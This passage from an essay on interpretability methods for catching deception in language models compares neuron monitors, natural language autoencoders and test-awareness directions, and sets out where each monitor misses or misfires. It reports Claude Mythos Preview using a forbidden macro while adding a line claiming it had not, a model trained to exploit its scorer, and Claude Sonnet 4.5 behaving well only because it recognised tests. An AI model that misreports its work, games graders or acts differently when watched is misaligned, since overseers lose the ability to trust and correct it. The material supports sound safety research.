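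Splitting also occurs in neurons, however. Cammarata trained versions of an image model across a 300-fold range of sizes. A small network had one neuron for many kinds of car, while larger ones had separate neurons for specific cars. A large language model could likewise represent deception with many neurons, each with one clear function. A monitor on any one of them would have the same low recall as a monitor on one child of a split latent.

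Overlap also returns, because neurons can grow offshoots during training, as Cammarata describes. One neuron for the letter pair "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain that pair. A neuron for the Titanic responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. These extensions are reasonable for someone trying to understand the model, but a deception neuron with an offshoot for crime fiction would raise false alarms. The share of neurons with one main job also doesn't measure how many lies a neuron misses, so the tests for gaps are still necessary.

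### Translating activations into text

Natural language autoencoders replace the dictionary of features with ordinary sentences. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues use two language models, both starting as copies of the model being studied. The verbalizer takes an activation and writes a description of up to about 500 tokens. The reconstructor then estimates the activation from that description alone. Training rewards descriptions that lead to accurate estimates.

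The verbalizer writes nonsense without preparation, so the team first trained it on summaries of the text that had produced each activation. The copies then typically explained 30% to 40% of the variance, and further training raised this to 60% to 80%. The vocabulary is open, so a description can combine concepts that have no latent in any dictionary.

Some descriptions contain signs of deception that a monitor should catch. In one training transcript, Claude Mythos Preview had to complete a task without using macros. It used one anyway and added a line to its code stating that it had not. The model didn't explain this in its visible output, but the descriptions referred to misleading a grader.

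In a more systematic audit, the team had an automated investigator look for the hidden motive of a model that Anthropic had trained to exploit flaws in the system that scored it. With the descriptions, the investigator could find this motive without access to the model's training data. SAEs didn't reliably help in any version of the test. They had latents for individual habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but none for the general idea behind them. The comparison somewhat favours the new method, because the verbalizer started as a copy of the audited model and so had already learned about the flaws.

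The method has gaps too. Descriptions from a layer two-thirds of the way through that model mentioned specific habits but not the motive, while those from an earlier layer mentioned both. In a test of whether Claude Opus 4.6 would resort to blackmail, the method flagged fewer transcripts for awareness of being tested than reading the model's own words did. The team had read 50 random tokens from responses thousands of tokens long. If 1% of tokens carry a readable sign of awareness, a sample of 50 misses them all about 60% of the time. But reading more tokens may not be enough, because even the descriptions of tokens next to an explicit statement of awareness showed no sign of it.

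The training objective can also favour omissions. The activations have length 1, so a deception component of length 0.05 at right angles to the rest accounts for only 0.25% of the squared length. Leaving it out of the description barely affects the reconstruction.

Descriptions can also contain false statements. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the verbalizer often invented details about the text, and that further training didn't reduce this. Given an article on Korean historical records, it named a source that the text didn't mention. Claims about general themes were more reliable than specific ones, and claims that recurred at several tokens were more likely to be true. But the team could check only claims about the text, and it is much harder to establish whether the same patterns hold for claims about what the model believes or intends.

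Editing a description of a model's activations provides some evidence that the description reflects something the model uses. For example, Claude Opus 4.6 normally ended one rhyming couplet with "rabbit". Researchers changed the rabbit in the description to a mouse, converted both versions back into activations and added the difference to the model's activations. The rhyme changed about half the time.

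A builder could turn the descriptions into an alarm by having another model search them for signs of deception, but the alarm could be unreliable. In one case, the team gave Claude Opus 4.6 a calculator that returned 492 for a sum whose answer was 491. The model reported 491 as the result without mentioning the discrepancy, and the description of that token referred to deception. This would have set off the alarm. But no earlier description referred to deception, so the team concluded that the model had noticed the mismatch rather than planned to deceive.

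Detecting test awareness had a similar problem. The method flagged 2 of 50 ordinary coding transcripts, both about designing tests. At that rate, a million conversations would produce 40,000 alarms. Reading 50 tokens of one conversation could also require a large model to write up to 25,000 tokens of description. The method therefore looks much better suited to investigating a few suspicious transcripts than to monitoring all traffic.

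### A direction that helped an audit

The audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5 shows how an internal direction can be useful without serving as an alarm. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* reports that the model's rate of misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing tests had unexpectedly fallen to zero. The model had become much better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action to pass them.

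Lindsey's team at Anthropic subtracted a direction for awareness of being tested from the model's activations while it ran. The misaligned behaviour then appeared in about 8% of cases. SAEs did not work better than this simpler method. For the later audit of Claude Opus 4.6, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe computing such directions from two matched prompts, only one of which told the model it was being tested.

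An investigation like this can succeed with an incomplete direction. If misaligned actions appear in 8% of test runs, 50 independent runs have a 98% chance of showing at least one. If the direction captured less of the model's awareness and the rate were only 4%, the chance would still be 87%. In either case, one misaligned action would show that the original score of zero was misleading. A tripwire, however, has to recognise each individual conversation in which the model behaves differently, so it misses every case the direction doesn't cover.

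### The dispute over what to work on

Researchers disagree about whether to keep improving these tools or to concentrate on particular safety tasks. Google DeepMind's interpretability team chose safety tasks in December 2025. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the team says it spent much of 2024 improving the trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction in SAEs without learning what a given reconstruction error meant in practice. It learned more from testing whether sparse probes would generalise better to unfamiliar data, which they mostly didn't.

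The team still considers SAEs powerful for discovering things nobody thought to look for. When the target is clear, it recommends building a dataset and trying simple methods first. It also recognises that a task can be a poor substitute for the real goal. For example, a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions could score highly on a benchmark but still miss strategic deception.

One commenter on the post objected that important discoveries often come from open-ended curiosity, and that Newton and Darwin could hardly have planned their work around its eventual uses. Another replied that nearly all progress comes from incremental work. The DeepMind team accepts that its approach might miss some breakthroughs. It wants part of the field to continue with basic science, but thinks too many researchers already prefer that kind of work.

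*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* objects that the pragmatic approach makes interpretability research compete with black-box methods on the same tasks, even though it has overhead that those methods avoid. The post argues that work then survives if it beats the baseline, whether or not it improves anyone's understanding. It also criticises natural language autoencoders for failing at both goals, because a reader can't trace which part of an activation led to a statement, and the verbalizer may invent the thoughts that the monitor is looking for.

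Cammarata is more hopeful about understanding models in depth, but would study the network's own neurons and circuits instead of training a second model to untangle them. Research on SAEs continues, including preliminary work on turn-averaged SAEs in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026).

The DeepMind team has the stronger case when a monitor has a defined target and good labels, since probes on raw activations have usually matched or beaten latents. Its case is weaker for kinds of deception that nobody has labelled, because a dataset can't include them until someone discovers them. A better dictionary, readable neurons or written descriptions could help most with those kinds.

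Dalili and Mahdavi, Gerasimov and colleagues, and Martin-Linares and Ling evaluate their new dictionaries on reconstruction and general benchmarks. They have not yet measured the share of lies caught at a fixed false alarm rate, which would show how useful the dictionaries are for monitoring. A design that halves absorption on weekdays and months might catch many more lies, or no more than before.
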